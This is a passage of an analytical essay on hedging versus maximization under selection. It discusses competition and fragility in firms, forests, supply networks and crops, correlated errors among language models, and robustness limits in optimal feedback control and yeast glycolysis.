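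The claim that hedgers are maximizers rules out some behaviour when its defenders limit what counts as an outcome. If outcomes include only money or offspring, and not how the agent got them, then the taxi passenger's circular trips fail to maximize, and so do the choices people usually make about Ellsberg's urn.

Defenders can also measure an agent's utility function and trust in one set of choices and use them to predict others, by a method Strzalecki describes. They infer the curvature of the utility function from the sure amount someone would accept in place of a bet with known odds, and θ, the measure of trust, from the lower amount the person would accept in place of the same bet with unknown odds. Suppose someone values an even chance of winning 10 at 5, and the same bet with unknown odds at 2.83. Multiplier preferences with θ = 5 fit these answers, and so does a maxmin rule that puts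 the lowest chance of winning at 28.3%. If the prize doubles to 20, the bet with unknown odds should be worth 5.66 under the maxmin rule but 3.37 under multiplier preferences. An ordinary maximizer who thought the odds even would value it at 10. The person's valuation of this bet can therefore rule out at least two of the three descriptions.

Data can also limit which models the agent fears. Hansen, Sargent and others choose θ so that the worst-case model would be hard to tell from the best guess with the evidence available. After 20 draws from the urn, with each ball put back, an observer would confuse the 88% chance feared at θ = 5 with an even chance only about 2% of the time, so the draws would have almost ruled it out. The 62% chance feared at θ = 20 is a more reasonable worry, because the observer would confuse it with an even chance nearly 30% of the time. Hansen and Marinacci (2016),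 in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification*, warn that without some limit of this kind, the agent may allow for so many possible errors that little useful advice is left.

A difficulty remains even with these restrictions. Hansen and Sargent point out that the axioms cover every conceivable bet, typically far more than an agent's decisions can produce. Selection tests only the bets an agent faces, so a strategy that fits one utility function perfectly on those bets may not fit it on others.

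## The view that competition rewards efficiency and leaves systems fragile

A firm without reserves can outcompete a cautious one as long as no shock comes. If shocks are rare enough, competition need not produce firms that hedge. It need not produce good long-run maximizers either, because a firm can succeed for decades without correctly weighing the risk of a rare disaster.

### A race against the next shock

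Suppose two firms start at the same size, but only one keeps reserves. Without reserves, the other grows 2% a year faster but has a 2% chance each year of meeting a shock that ruins it. This lean firm has a 67% chance of surviving 20 years (0.98²⁰). If it survives, it will be 1.49 times as large as its cautious rival (1.02²⁰).

| Years | Chance that the lean firm is intact | Its relative size if intact | Its average relative size, with ruin as zero |
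|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 67% | 1.49 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 49% | 2.00 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 13% | 7.24 | 0.96 |

The two firms do almost equally well on average, but for more than 30 years the lean firm is more likely than not to be ahead. That would still be true if it grew only 0.5% a year faster than its rival, because even a small lead counts as being ahead. But its average size after 20 years would then be only 74% of its rival's.

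The mathematics of long-run growth implies that the cautious firm is almost certain to win eventually, provided it survives long enough. Suppose that lenders and customers desert any firm whose rival is 25% larger. The lean firm gains that lead in a little over 11 years, and there is an 80% chance that no shock comes first. A manager who stays for five years has a 90% chance of leaving before any shock.

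The outcome also depends on whether shocks hit firms separately. If they do, the industry loses 2% of its lean firms a year, and the others' faster growth almost makes up for the loss, so lean and cautious firms keep roughly equal shares of the market. If one shock ruins every lean firm, lean firms hold 60% of the market after 20 quiet years and then lose all of it when the shock comes. Cautious firms can take over afterwards only if some are still in business.

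### Highly optimized tolerance

Fragility can also result from careful protection. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle give that name to systems that design or evolution has tuned to withstand expected hazards but that remain very sensitive to unexpected ones. Their example is a forest on a grid of 32 by 32 squares, where each square holds a tree or is left empty as a firebreak. A spark is more likely to land in some areas than in others, and it burns the tree it hits and every tree connected to it. The yield is the average share of squares that still hold a tree after a spark.

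Carlson and Doyle started with an empty grid and added trees one at a time, always where a tree would raise the expected yield most. They compare this procedure to natural selection. The yield rose above 0.9, with firebreaks concentrated where sparks were common and large unbroken blocks of trees where they were rare. In such a forest, one stray tree in a firebreak lets fire through to the next block. If sparks start landing evenly across the grid, large fires become more common than small ones.

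Manning, Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, derive the best allocation in a simpler setting without a map. Hazard *i* strikes with probability *p*ᵢ and receives an amount *r*ᵢ of protection. Suppose that the loss it causes is inversely proportional to its protection, so that it equals *c*/*r*ᵢ, and that the total protection is fixed at *R*. The planner then has to choose the amounts that minimize

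Σ *p*ᵢ · *c*/*r*ᵢ, subject to Σ *r*ᵢ = *R*

A little extra protection against hazard *i* reduces the expected loss at the rate *p*ᵢ*c*/*r*ᵢ². At the best allocation this rate is the same for every hazard, since otherwise the planner could gain by moving protection from one to another. It follows that

*r*ᵢ ∝ √*p*ᵢ and loss ∝ 1/√*p*ᵢ

A hazard that is 100 times rarer therefore gets a tenth of the protection and does ten times the damage. If losses fall with the square of protection, it gets about a fifth of the protection and does about 22 times the damage.

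For example, suppose one hazard has a 10% chance of occurring each year and another has a 0.1% chance, with 11 units of protection to divide between them and *c* equal to 100.

| Units for the common and the rare hazard | Expected yearly loss if the odds are right | Expected yearly loss if both hazards are equally common |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 1 | 1.10 | 11.00 |
| 8 and 3 | 1.28 | 4.58 |
| 5.5 and 5.5 | 1.84 | 3.64 |

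The rare hazard does damage of 100 under the first allocation. By the planner's own standard this allocation isn't a mistake, because shifting protection to the rare hazard would raise the expected loss. Shifting two units would raise it by 17%. But if the rare hazard is much more likely than the planner assumed, the allocation is a mistake, and the same shift can cut the expected loss by more than half. It is also a mistake if a loss of 100 would bankrupt the planner.

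Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, studied a version of the forest in which protection against disaster reduced the average yield even less. Instead of maximizing yield, they maximized a utility function that gives extra weight to large losses. On a grid of 128 by 128 squares, the average yield fell from 0.904 to 0.900 with moderate risk aversion and to 0.888 with stronger risk aversion, and the chance of losing the whole forest disappeared. They caution that the loss of yield could be larger in other models. They also suggest that blind evolution might maximize yield alone, although selection over long periods might favour the safer forest. The disasters in the original forest thus come from maximizing average yield, and a different objective would have avoided most of them.

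*Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding* (2000) reports excellent agreement with data on web traffic and forest fires. Under the allocation model, quadrupling a size threshold should halve the number of fires above it, which roughly matches records of real fires. Under the version that Newman and colleagues solved, the number should fall to an eighth. Manning and colleagues trace the difference to whether firebreaks are scarce or plentiful. A good fit is still weak evidence, because random processes without design can produce similar patterns, and Carlson and Doyle call such patterns the least important feature of their theory.

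In biology, *Degeneracy* points out that selection can favour a new component that creates a weakness, as long as the conditions it guards against are more frequent and more damaging than those it makes worse. In *A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance Reveals Fragile Cell-Cycle Mechanisms*, Nayak, Salim and colleagues (2008) analysed three computer models of cell division and found that fragile mechanisms were among the targets of cancer treatments in clinical trials.

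### Who pays for resilience and who benefits

Unlike a single planner, a firm does not bear every loss, so it may buy less protection than it and its partners would want together. For example, a second supplier might cost a carmaker $1 million a year and prevent a stoppage that has a 2% chance of happening each year. The stoppage would cost the carmaker $40 million and its dealers and other suppliers $30 million. The second supplier would save $1.4 million a year on average, but the carmaker would get only $0.8 million of this, so it declines.

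Correlated failures make the problem worse. If two suppliers each fail in one year out of 100, independently of each other, they fail together in one year out of 10,000. If both buy chips from the same factory and fail only when it does, they fail together in one year out of 100. Each firm that starts relying on a common component makes a shared failure more damaging, but most of the extra damage falls on others. Firms also have an incentive to avoid the common component, since a firm that can still deliver when its rivals can't may earn unusually high profits.

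Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues (2011), in *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance*, tested the effect of divided ownership by splitting the 128-by-128 forest among as many as 16,384 owners, each of whom cared only about their own trees. The worst fires grew larger as the number of owners increased. When planting was free, total yield fell only slightly with up to a few hundred owners, but fell almost to zero with 4,096.

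Owners of medium-sized plots, however, built firebreaks around their own land even where lightning was rare. When the researchers moved the area that lightning hit most often, forests with between 16 and 1,024 owners lost less than the forest with a single planner. So competition made disasters larger but also gave some protection against mistaken assumptions about where lightning would strike.

### A supply network at the edge

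Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2020), in *Supply Network Formation and Fragility*, model an economy in which each firm needs several specialized inputs and has several possible suppliers for each. A link to a supplier works with probability *x*. A firm can produce only if, for every input, at least one working link leads to a supplier that can itself produce. If a fraction *r* of suppliers can produce, and each firm needs *m* inputs with *n* possible suppliers for each, the fraction of firms that can produce at the next stage is

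(1 − (1 − *xr*)ⁿ)ᵐ

Applying the formula repeatedly gives the effect of longer supply chains. The results below are for two inputs with two possible suppliers each.

| Chance that a link works | Firms able to produce after 5 stages | After 15 stages | In the limit of very long chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| 85% | 90% | 87% | 86% |
| 80% | 74% | under 0.1% | 0% |

The tipping point for very long chains is *x* = 27/32, or about 84.4%. At that point, 79% of firms can still produce, but none can if the links are slightly weaker. Elliott and colleagues call this drop a precipice. An economy near it withstands separate breakdowns because other suppliers fill in. But a small shock that weakens every link at once, such as tighter credit or a backlog in the commercial courts, can stop production almost everywhere.

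A planner who chose the strength of all the links would never stop near the precipice, because a little more investment there brings an enormous gain. Independent firms can stop there, because a firm gains little from strengthening its own links when most suppliers are reliable, so it cuts back. As others do the same, fewer firms can produce, and the ones still producing earn more, which makes investment attractive again. Over a range of costs and profits, these two incentives balance only at the precipice.

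In the model, supply networks are fragile only when the profitability of production, relative to the cost of maintaining links, falls within a middle range. Above that range, firms invest enough to keep the network away from the edge of collapse, and below it they don't invest at all. Elliott and colleagues assume that firms cannot repair their links quickly after a shock. The result shows that competition can leave a network at the edge without any firm making a mistake, but it doesn't show how many real networks are there.

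### One trait in most of the corn

The US corn crop of 1970 is the classic case of a shared weakness. To make hybrid seed, companies cross two lines of corn, and workers used to remove the pollen-bearing tassels from one of them by hand. A trait called Texas male-sterile cytoplasm made this unnecessary, because plants with it produce no pollen. Bauer estimates in *The Corn Blight Problem* that 85 to 90% of the corn grown in 1970 carried the trait. A new strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight especially damaged these plants. The strain spread from Florida to Minnesota and Ontario between February and late August.

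In July, forecasters had expected 83.1 bushels per acre, but the December estimate was 71.7. Total production fell about 700 million bushels short of the original forecast of 4.8 billion. Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, puts the cost at $1.0 billion, or at least $6 billion in 2015 dollars.

It is uncertain how much of the shortfall the fungus caused. Bauer says severe drought in some areas contributed, whereas agro.biodiver.se's *Blight is right* (2012) says the weather that year was fine. It also accepts that yields fell more sharply in some other years because of drought and floods.

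According to AgWeb's *When the Corn Died*, the plant pathologist Art Hooker noted in the spring of 1970 that seed companies were using many different inbred lines, which made their corn hybrids genetically varied. But most of those hybrids had the same cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus.

Don Duvick, chief corn breeder at the seed company Pioneer, said in MPR's *Crop seeds, part 1* (1984) that breeders had not known the trait made plants susceptible. In recollections published by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2025), a researcher describes an early field test that compared pairs of plants identical except for the trait. Only the plants with the trait were susceptible. Bauer dates the first signs in American fields to 1969, when the trait was already widespread. It had lowered the cost of seed since the early 1960s, so companies had little reason to give it up before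 the weakness appeared.

*Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* disputes the usual verdict that breeders and seed companies made a terrible mistake. It describes the epidemic as an unlucky result of an advance in efficiency, and stresses that the epidemic lasted only one year. This account is compatible with the view that competition creates fragility, because that view doesn't assume anyone was careless.

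### Parts that stop a factory

In 1998, strikes at two General Motors parts plants shut down 100 other parts plants and then 26 assembly plants. Elliott and colleagues report that the stoppages reduced the company's earnings by $2.83 billion. In March 2000, a fire at a Philips chip plant stopped production at the phone maker Ericsson, which lost hundreds of millions of dollars in sales and later left the mobile phone business. In September 2026, a supply problem stopped production of Ford's best-selling F-150 truck at a plant near Detroit for nearly a week, according to Claims Journal's *Ford F-150 Truck Production Down Nearly A Week at Michigan Plant* (2026).

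These cases imply different things about selection. General Motors absorbed its loss and kept operating, so the episode did little to remove whatever had made it vulnerable. Ericsson gave up the business, though the fire may not have been the only reason.

Disruptions are also more frequent than any single cause suggests. If a firm faces 50 independent kinds of disruption, each with a 1% chance of occurring in a given year, it has a 39% chance of meeting at least one that year. Elliott and colleagues cite an industry count of 1,069 disruptions worldwide in six months of 2018. Where shocks are this common, a firm without reserves will soon suffer for it, so selection can favour caution. The timing argument is strongest for shocks that come once in several decades.

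### Language models that make the same mistakes

Shared software creates a similar risk. Carlson and Doyle observe that a computer network can lose a router with little harm but is extremely sensitive to software bugs, since one bug can affect every machine that runs the same program. For AI, recent measurements suggest that buying from several companies reduces this risk less than expected, even though each company trains its own models.

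Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. In another comparison, of 349 models on 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Some of this agreement may be harmless, since one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others, and independent test-takers would also tend to choose it.

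Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which 20 firms each picked a language model at random to rank the same applicants, and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of the applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked them at random. Some of the excluded applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so error doesn't explain all of the difference. Still, an applicant whom one model wrongly rejects is less likely to get an interview at another firm.

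The errors were also similar in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Among human forecasters, it gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3, though that range comes from earlier research. If three equally accurate forecasters have errors that average zero, the expected squared error of their combined forecast is

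σ² · (1 + 2ρ)/3

where σ² is the expected squared error of one forecaster and ρ is the correlation. With ρ = 0.77, combining the three reduces the squared error by only 15%. With ρ = 0.2, the reduction would be 53%.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may differ. But if accuracy makes errors more alike, as Kim and colleagues found, better models will not necessarily bring back variety. Users who each choose the most accurate model may all be exposed to the same mistake. Users have some private reason to choose differently. Kim and colleagues cite Raghavan's work on a game in which players gain from being both accurate and unlike their competitors, so a player can do better by choosing a less accurate model that fewer rivals use.

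### Do firms learn from shocks?

The usual reply is that firms notice fragility and pay to reduce it, by holding larger inventories, finding second suppliers or accepting regulation. *GM locks in $4.5bn facility to secure auto parts supply* (Vimal, 2026) reports that General Motors entered a $4.5 billion programme of payment commitments in August 2026, meant to protect its supply of parts from severe weather, cyberattacks and other disruptions. The $4.5 billion is the size of the facility, so it is not comparable to a $4.5 billion stock of spare parts.

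Some safeguards cost firms very little. Elliott and colleagues describe research on New York garment makers, who visited their suppliers, questioned odd instructions and exchanged gifts to maintain good relations. The clothing trade is competitive, so this example shows that firms under pressure don't remove every safeguard.

Farmers responded to the corn blight within a year. Outside the Deep South, Bauer reports, they planted 5 to 20% more resistant seed in 1971 than experts had expected. But their response depended on recent experience, and they planted relatively more resistant seed where the blight had hit hard and relatively more susceptible seed where crops had escaped it. Most of the improvement in 1971 came from cool, dry weather in July and August, which slowed the fungus. The country harvested record yields even though about 55% of the acreage in the Corn Belt had slight or mild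 infections.

One season cannot show how long such caution lasts, and caution about rare shocks has to last a long time. A shock with a yearly chance of 2% comes once every 50 years on average, which is longer than most careers. If a firm builds a reserve after one shock and then trims it by 5% a year, on average less than a third of the reserve will be left when the next shock arrives. If shocks came every few years, the same firm would still have most of its reserve at the next one.

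Regulation can help by making every firm hold reserves, which removes the advantage of going without them. This works only if unregulated competitors cannot take over the market. Vorobeychik and colleagues tried something similar in their forest model by fining owners for planting trees, with mixed results.

Regulators also have to know which failures the alternatives would share. In 1970, a rule requiring farmers to plant several different hybrids might have done little good, because most hybrids on the market carried the same trait. A rule requiring a bank to consult AI models from three different companies could fail for the same reason.

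## Whether optimal designs must be fragile

The forests that Carlson and Doyle tuned for highly optimized tolerance burned badly when sparks fell in unexpected places, but one example cannot show that every optimal design has this weakness. Feedback control, the engineering of systems that correct their own errors, is one of the few fields with theorems on this question. Some guarantee that an optimal design is robust, and others rule out any such guarantee.

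### Feedback and stability margins

A feedback controller measures what a system is doing, compares it with a target and acts to reduce the difference. Someone adjusting a shower does this by hand. The gain is the strength of the response, which here is how much the temperature changes for a given turn of the tap. If the tap is more sensitive than the person expects, each correction overshoots. If the pipe is long, the water responds late, so the person turns the tap too far before feeling the change. With too much gain or delay, the system becomes unstable, meaning that its deviations from the target keep growing. The water then swings between too hot and too cold, going further each time.

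A stability margin is the amount of error a feedback loop can take before it becomes unstable. The gain margin is the factor by which the real gain can differ from the expected one. The phase margin is the extra delay the loop can take, measured in degrees, with 360° for a full cycle of oscillation. Delay matters because a correction that arrives half a cycle late pushes in the same direction as the error. *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, a NASA study by Grauer, reports that aircraft designers typically require a gain margin of a factor of two in either direction and a phase margin of 45°.

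The standard optimal controller, the linear-quadratic regulator, minimizes a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared control effort. In its basic form it measures the full state, which is every quantity that determines how the system will move, such as position and speed. Postlethwaite (2000), in *Re: question about robustness of LQR controllers*, lists its guaranteed stability margins. The real gain can be any amount higher than expected or up to 50% lower, and the phase can be off by at least 60°. Minimizing this sum produces these margins even when the designer doesn't specify them, so optimality alone does not make a design fragile.

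### An optimal controller with almost no margin

Most controllers cannot measure everything, and their sensors are noisy. The optimal solution is to add a Kalman filter, which estimates the state by combining the measurements with predictions from a model. The regulator acts on these estimates as if they were exact. Postlethwaite notes that the guarantees no longer hold for this combination, the linear-quadratic-Gaussian controller. In 1978 John Doyle, who later worked on the forest model, published a counterexample proving that no guarantee is possible.

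His system has two state variables:

d*x*₁/d*t* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *w*

d*x*₂/d*t* = *x*₂ + *m* · *u* + *w*

Here *u* is the controller's command, *w* is a random disturbance, and *m* is the actual gain, which the model takes to be 1. Without control, any deviation grows exponentially. The only sensor measures *x*₁, with noise. The designer chooses *q*, the weight on deviations relative to control effort, and σ, the assumed strength of the disturbance relative to the sensor noise. Two numbers then describe the optimal controller:

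*f* = 2 + √(4 + *q*) and *d* = 2 + √(4 + σ)

The command is −*f* times the sum of the two estimated states. The filter corrects both estimates by *d* times the difference between the measurement and the filter's prediction.

Deviations in such a system behave like e^(*st*), where *s* is a root of a polynomial. They die out only if every root has a negative real part, which requires every coefficient of the polynomial to be positive. If the controller could measure both states, the polynomial would be

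*s*² + (*mf* − 2)*s* + 1

The system would then be stable whenever *mf* is greater than 2. With *q* = 60, *f* is 10, so any gain above 0.2 would be enough.

With estimated states, the polynomial has degree four and its constant term is

1 + (1 − *m*)*df*

This is positive only if *m* is less than 1 + 1/(*df*). With *q* = σ = 60, both *f* and *d* are 10 and *df* is 100, so a gain just over 1% too high makes the optimal design unstable. A gain about 7% too low also makes it unstable. The filter predicts the effect of every command using a gain of 1, so a wrong gain spoils the estimates as well as the motion.

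Increasing *q* or σ shrinks the margin further, toward zero. Doyle noted that engineers had often used such settings to make their designs *less* sensitive to errors. Reducing *q* and σ helps only a little, because *df* is always more than 16, so no choice of settings allows the gain to be more than 6.25% too high.

The counterexample shows that no single margin holds for every system, but each system may still have its own. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) proves that an optimal controller of this kind tolerates some error in its model, and that the amount depends on the system. For small errors, the paper's upper limit on the loss in performance grows with the square of the error. An optimal controller can therefore work well with a slightly wrong model, but the designer has to check how much error the system allows.

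### What more tolerance costs

Doyle's system can also show how much performance a designer gives up for robustness. Suppose the designer keeps the optimal controller with *q* = σ = 60 but increases the filter's correction to its estimate of *x*₂, the state that the commands drive directly, so that the filter relies less on its predictions. The figures below are calculated from the equations above.

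| Correction to the estimate of *x*₂ | Gains at which the system is stable | Average cost if the model is exact |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (optimal) | 0.93 to 1.01 | 100% |
| 12 | 0.87 to 1.03 | 111% |
| 20 | 0.71 to 1.11 | 179% |
| 60 | 0.43 to 1.51 | 678% |

Adding some tolerance requires a fairly small sacrifice, but adding a lot requires a very large one. Other designs may provide the same tolerance with less sacrifice, since this one changes only a single number.

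A designer minimizing expected cost could include uncertainty about the gain in the calculation. Any chance of a gain above 1.01 would then rule out the original optimum, because the cost of an unstable system grows without limit. But if the designer uses a bell curve, which gives every gain some probability, the expected cost of all four designs is infinite and the calculation cannot rank them. To rank them, the designer also has to decide which gains are impossible, or how much damage an unstable system could really do.

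Learning by trial and error does not remove the weakness. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a version of Doyle's system in which the controller acts every tenth of a second. The optimal controller for this version fails if the gain is 0.07% too high. They then searched for a controller by reinforcement learning, adjusting four numbers to improve the reward from 30,000 random starting points. To save time, they calculated the rewards exactly instead of estimating them from simulations. The best controller they found had a reward 8.3% worse than the optimum and failed if the gain was 1.1% too high or 3.7% too low.

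The search rewarded performance at one fixed gain, so fragility at other gains did not count against a controller. When Venkataraman and Seiler added random perturbations to the commands during training, the margins improved. Larger perturbations made the controller more robust but reduced its performance. The system is tiny, but the result fits Omohundro's point that evolution corrects only weaknesses that actual situations expose.

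### Robust controllers that were fragile

Robust control arose partly in response to such problems. Designers specify a set of possible model errors and look for the controller that does best in the worst case. This is still optimization, and in some settings it gives the same controller as risk-sensitive control. Doyle (1996), in *Robust and optimal control*, wrote that the distinction between the two fields had effectively disappeared.

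In *Robust, fragile, or optimal?*, Keel and Bhattacharyya (1997) showed that these controllers can be fragile too. They found, in examples from published work, that tiny changes in a controller's coefficients could make the system unstable. The designers had guarded against errors in their model of the system but not against errors in the controller, whose coefficients real circuits and computers can only approximate.

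In the first example, the designers had maximized how far the gain could rise, and the system stayed stable up to 3.5 times the expected gain. But it became unstable if the gain fell by 0.1%. Mäkilä (1999) criticized the analysis in *Fragility and robustness puzzles*. Moreira and Basilio, in *Fragility problem revisited*, credit him with finding that this controller came from an inaccurate calculation. The corrected version still failed if the gain fell by 0.35%, and tolerated errors of only 0.14% in its coefficients.

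Moreira and Basilio blame fragility on the choice of what to optimize. Raising the highest gain at which the system was stable also raised the lowest, until it was almost at the expected value. When they optimized for tolerance of gain and phase errors together, the system was stable at gains from 0.75 to 1.50, and the controller tolerated errors of 14% in its coefficients.

Another example, a controller for a magnetic suspension system, was much less fragile than it seemed. By Keel and Bhattacharyya's measure, it tolerated errors of only about 10⁻¹³ percent. Their measure divides the smallest harmful change by the overall size of all the coefficients, which here ranged from about a thousand to nearly 10¹⁸. The smallest harmful change was an 80% cut in one of the smallest coefficients, which is tiny compared with the largest. When Moreira and Basilio let every coefficient vary by the same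 percentage, the controller tolerated changes of 6.58%.

Mäkilä had already replied to the original paper in Mäkilä, Keel and Bhattacharyya (1998), *Comments on "Robust, fragile, or optimal?"*. He argued that the problem was well known, that the examples were poor, and that a different goal or a different way of building the controller would solve it. Keel and Bhattacharyya rejected every point. The later calculations mostly support Mäkilä, since better goals did produce sturdier controllers. But the first controller was fragile, and a designer can choose a better goal only after realizing which errors matter.

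### A limit that no controller avoids

The fragility in all these examples came from optimizing for a model or a list of errors that left something out, and a better design could reduce it. Another kind of fragility, which follows from a law found by the engineer Hendrik Bode, remains even if the model is perfect.

Let *S*(ω) be the effect of a disturbance at frequency ω with feedback, divided by its effect without feedback. A value below 1 means that the controller suppresses the disturbance, and a value above 1 means that it amplifies it. For a linear system whose response fades fast enough at high frequencies, Bode's sensitivity integral is

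∫ ln |*S*(ω)| dω = π · Σ *p*ᵢ

The integral runs over all frequencies from zero upwards. The sum on the right adds up the growth rates of the unstable motions in the system and the controller. If there are no unstable motions, the sum is zero, so any suppression at some frequencies requires an equal amount of amplification at others. Any unstable motion makes the sum positive, so amplification has to exceed suppression.

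Suppose a stable system's controller halves all disturbances at frequencies up to 10 radians per second. This contributes 10 · ln 0.5, or −6.9, to the integral. If the controller spreads the amplification evenly over the next 10 radians per second, it doubles disturbances there. If it can spread the amplification over the next 30, it increases disturbances there by only 26%.

Amplification also makes a system more sensitive to model errors. Grauer defines an overall stability margin as 1 divided by the peak of |*S*|. A peak of 2 guarantees stability if the gain doubles or the phase is off by 29°, and a higher peak guarantees it only for smaller errors.

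The amplification would be negligible if it could be spread over an infinite range of frequencies. In *Respect the Unstable*, a lecture to control engineers, Stein (1989) explained that this is impossible in practice because real hardware stops responding as the model predicts above some frequency, which he called the available bandwidth. Nearly all the amplification must therefore occur below that frequency. He compared a control designer to someone digging a ditch, who can choose where to pile the dirt but cannot get rid of it.

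His first illustration was balancing a stick on one hand. A falling stick of length *L* tips over at a rate of √(*g*/*L*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, so shorter sticks fall faster. In the printed version of the lecture, Stein (2003) puts a person's available bandwidth at 10 to 15 radians per second. If it is 12, the lowest level at which the person can hold |*S*| across that whole range is 2.3 for a one-metre stick, 4.5 for a 30-centimetre stick and 13 for a 10-centimetre stick. At such levels, a very small error in the person's movements is enough to drop the stick.

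### The X-29

The X-29 was a research aircraft with forward-swept wings, which first flew in 1984. Its designers made it unstable on purpose. A stable aircraft needs a tail that pushes downwards, which adds weight and works against the lift of the wings. The designers wanted the X-29 to be slightly unstable at supersonic speeds, but this made it much more unstable at lower speeds. There, a deviation could grow at a rate of 6 per second, doubling in about 0.12 seconds. No pilot could have controlled it for long without a computer.

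Stein estimated the best possible peak of |*S*| with a simple sketch. Let |*S*| rise in proportion to frequency up to Ω₁, the limit of good performance, stay at its peak *M* up to the available bandwidth Ωₐ, and equal 1 beyond that. Bode's integral then becomes

Ω₁(ln *M* − 1) + (Ωₐ − Ω₁) ln *M* = π*p*

and so

*M* = exp[(π*p* + Ω₁)/Ωₐ]

For the X-29, *p* was 6, Ω₁ was 3 and Ωₐ was about 40, which gives a peak of about 1.73. The best phase margin Stein could get from a realistic version of this sketch was 35°, short of the 45° that military rules required. Several teams had looked for a controller that met the rules, but none found one. The aircraft flew only because the authorities relaxed the requirement.

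Grauer checked this account against detailed models of the aircraft. The peak of |*S*| differed across three versions of one control loop, but the integral was 9.5872 in all three, as Bode's law requires. Stein's estimate of the peak was less accurate. At 90% of the speed of sound, his formula gives about 1.6, whereas the models give 2.7 with the main controls and 2.0 with the backup controls.

Grauer also found that the bandwidth limit came mainly from the actuators that move the control surfaces, in combination with the controller. Stein had attributed it to the flexing of the airframe and the speed of the computer. One component of the controller had raised the available bandwidth from about 25 to 40 radians per second, so the limit depends partly on the design, although the total in Bode's integral does not.

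NASA's X-59, built to fly faster than sound without a loud boom, is about half as unstable as the X-29, but its airframe starts to flex at about half the frequency. Its engineers also had trouble meeting the usual requirements and worked out lower ones for its mission. Stein's formula was too optimistic for the X-59 when Grauer estimated the bandwidth from the hardware. Direct calculations for 203 flight conditions showed acceptable margins. Grauer concludes that the formula is useful for insight but too imprecise to set limits for a real design.

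In an unstable system, a large enough deviation also overwhelms any controller, because parts such as an aircraft's control surfaces can move only so far and so fast. In Stein's simulations of the X-29, the aircraft handled small commands, but once its control surfaces reached their top speed, a slightly larger command sent it out of control. A prototype of the Saab Gripen, another unstable aircraft, crashed on landing in February 1989. Stein cites media reports that blamed the controller's behaviour when the control surfaces reached this limit, though the official investigation was still going on when he spoke.

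Bode's law limits what a controller can do with a given aircraft, but designers can change the aircraft. The X-29 could have had larger margins with a less unstable airframe or faster actuators, if its designers had accepted the extra drag, weight or expense. Stein expected later aircraft to be less unstable for this reason, and suggested that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the growth rate of the instability, compared with less than seven times for the X-29.

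### Efficiency and fragility in yeast

Evolution faces similar limits. In glycolysis, cells break down glucose to make ATP, the molecule that powers most of their activities. The first steps use ATP, and later steps produce twice as much. In yeast, the concentrations of the chemicals involved sometimes oscillate, and biologists have long wondered whether the oscillations have a purpose. Chandra, Buzi and Doyle (2011), in *Glycolytic Oscillations and Limits on Robust Efficiency*, argue that they have none and are a side effect of a trade-off between robustness and efficiency.

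Their model has two variables, the level of ATP, *y*, and the level of the intermediate chemicals. The first reaction uses *q* molecules of ATP and the second produces *q* + 1, for a net gain of one. ATP drives the first reaction with strength *a*, but also inhibits its enzyme with strength *h*, so that a cell with plenty of ATP makes less. Near the normal level of *y* = 1, a small change Δ*y* changes the rate of the first reaction by (*a* − *h*)Δ*y*. If the cell's demand for ATP rises by a fraction δ, this rate must eventually rise by δ as well, which gives

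|Δ*y*/δ| = 1/(*h* − *a*)

Strong inhibition therefore keeps the ATP level steady. With *a* = 1 and *h* = 3, a 10% rise in demand lowers ATP by 5%.

But inhibition that is too strong makes the cell oscillate. When ATP falls, the first reaction speeds up, and it uses ATP before the second reaction pays any back, so the correction at first makes the shortage worse. The system is stable only if

0 < *h* − *a* < [*k* + *g*(1 + *q*)]/*q*

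where *k* is the rate of the second reaction and *g* is the strength with which ATP inhibits that reaction's enzyme. A higher *k* requires more enzyme or a more efficient one, and a higher *g* requires a more complex one. Both cost the cell resources.

Chandra and colleagues also derived limits on any linear controller of the first enzyme, however complex. The table applies their formulas with *a* = *q* = 1.

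| *k* | *g* | Smallest lasting change in ATP, relative to the change in demand | Lowest possible peak of \|*S*\| with any controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.41 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.33 | 1.55 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.20 | 1.37 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.17 | 1.30 |

A cell can therefore reduce its fragility by devoting more resources to enzymes, but better control of the first enzyme cannot lower the peak below these values. In *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Autocatalytic Pathways*, Siami, Motee and colleagues (2017) proved similar limits for nonlinear models and longer chains of reactions, and found that better performance comes with larger tradeoffs as the chain gets longer.

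Yeast seems to have evolved a more complex enzyme in exchange for some robustness. With *a* = *q* = 1, the system is stable at every value of *k* if *h* − 1 lies between 0 and 2*g*, so random variation in the amount of enzyme would not make a cell in this range oscillate. Chandra and colleagues report that most estimates for real cells fall within it. They infer that evolution favoured this exchange, which fits the view that selection produces hedgers. It also fits the view that hedging is maximization, since enzyme levels vary in every generation and selection can act on the net benefit of the more complex enzyme.

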